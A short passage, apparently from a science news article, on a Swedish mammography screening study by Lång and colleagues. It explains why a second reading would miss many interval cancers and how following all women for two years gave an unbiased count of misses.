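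A second reading would not have found all of them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% of cancers that appeared between screenings had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Some of the rest were probably too faint to see or had not yet grown. The Swedish researchers could count these cancers because they followed all the women, whatever their score, for at least two years, so their measure of misses did not depend on which mammograms had received extra attention.
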